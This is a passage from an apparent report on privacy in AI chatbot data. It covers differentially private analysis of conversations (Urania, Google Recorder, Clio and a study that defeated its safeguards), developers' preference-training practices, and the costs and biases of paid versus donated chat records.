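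Google's Recorder app sends transcripts off the phone if users have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that the phone encrypts the transcripts so that only approved, publicly inspectable software can open them, inside hardware that Google's staff can't access. A language model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and only totals with added noise leave the hardware. Unlike ordinary private training, this arrangement protects the raw text from the company as well as limiting what the statistics reveal, but it depends on secure hardware with known weaknesses.

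*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Urania, a system that works on ordinary chat logs. Urania clusters conversations privately, extracts keywords from each one, and adds noise to the keyword counts so that only common words remain. A language model then summarizes each cluster from those words alone. An attack meant to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data had an AUROC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simple imitation of Clio. That difference is small, and the formal limit set by differential privacy is the better reason to trust Urania. Stronger privacy makes the summaries cover fewer topics.

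In 2026, Google used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) reports a total ε of at most 0.04 for everything released. An observer who started at even odds about whether a given conversation was included could become at most 51% certain. The guarantee appears to cover each conversation separately, so fifty from the same person could add up to ε = 2. Even so, it is far stronger than any guarantee that private preference training has achieved with useful results, because counting requires much less information about each person than training does.

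Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, relies on several layers of software instead of noise. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how one model extracts the topic of each chat and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar chats, drops small groups, summarizes the rest and has another model check the summaries for leaks. Anthropic opened the system to some outside researchers in August 2026, and the auditors it hired could not re-identify any user. However, Annamalai and colleagues defeated the safeguards in up to 65% of cases on a local copy with invented medical chats. Kairouz works at Google Research, which developed the formal alternative, but the result shows that layered safeguards can all fail together.

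### Whether developers use differential privacy for preference training

None of these deployed systems trains a chatbot on preference records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on training describe procedural measures, such as filtering and de-identifying chats. Google's help page on connected apps vaguely mentions techniques "like differential privacy". Apple says it doesn't use people's interactions to train its foundation models. None of these documents states that the company applies differential privacy to preference training on consumer chats, though Google's comes closest.

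Google gained much of the expertise needed for private training by building VaultGemma, a privately trained model. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* reports that Google released the model for researchers and developers. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists an October 2026 post titled "Toward provably private learning from federated data", so the company is also working to move from private counting to private training. But VaultGemma's guarantee covers the text that model was trained on and doesn't protect Gemini's users.

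### Paid and donated conversations

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by paying for preference records. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a record from crowd workers costs about $1.30. If a language model both invents the conversation and judges the answers, a record costs one or two cents and involves no users.

In one study, researchers trained three open models on synthetic and human records, spending the same amount on each. With budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic records did at least as well as human ones on helpfulness, and most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars. Human records did better for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarization, human records never matched synthetic ones. Mixing the two didn't help.

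Human feedback is still needed despite this result. A language model judged the final answers, which may have favored training on another model's judgments, although the judge agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Adding more synthetic records also soon stopped helping, while adding more human records kept improving the models. Models also can't give firsthand accounts of experiences such as starting lithium.

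At $1.30 each, a million records from crowd workers would cost $1.3 million, which a large chatbot company can easily afford. Clinicians would charge much more, but the price still weakens any claim that a company has no alternative to its users' chats. The better argument for using those chats is that paid workers don't ask the same questions as patients.

Volunteers can supply real questions, as WildChat's users did in return for free access to a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella instead paid people to donate their ChatGPT histories, and 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information.

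Neither collection includes the chats of people who declined, so it is unclear how far donors differ from other users. There are some signs that they do. The 212 Indian donors who also shared their search and video histories included 174 men and only 18 people aged 45 or over. WildChat's anonymous users were probably unusual too. A reward model trained on these chats could learn the tastes of young men or anonymous users and apply them to everyone.

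Developers could correct for age and gender by giving underrepresented donors more weight, but weighting can't recover questions that nobody donated. A company could get more people to donate by asking about one conversation at a time, after it has ended, and showing the user exactly what it would keep. Dana might then donate her question about blood tests and hold back the part about her brother.
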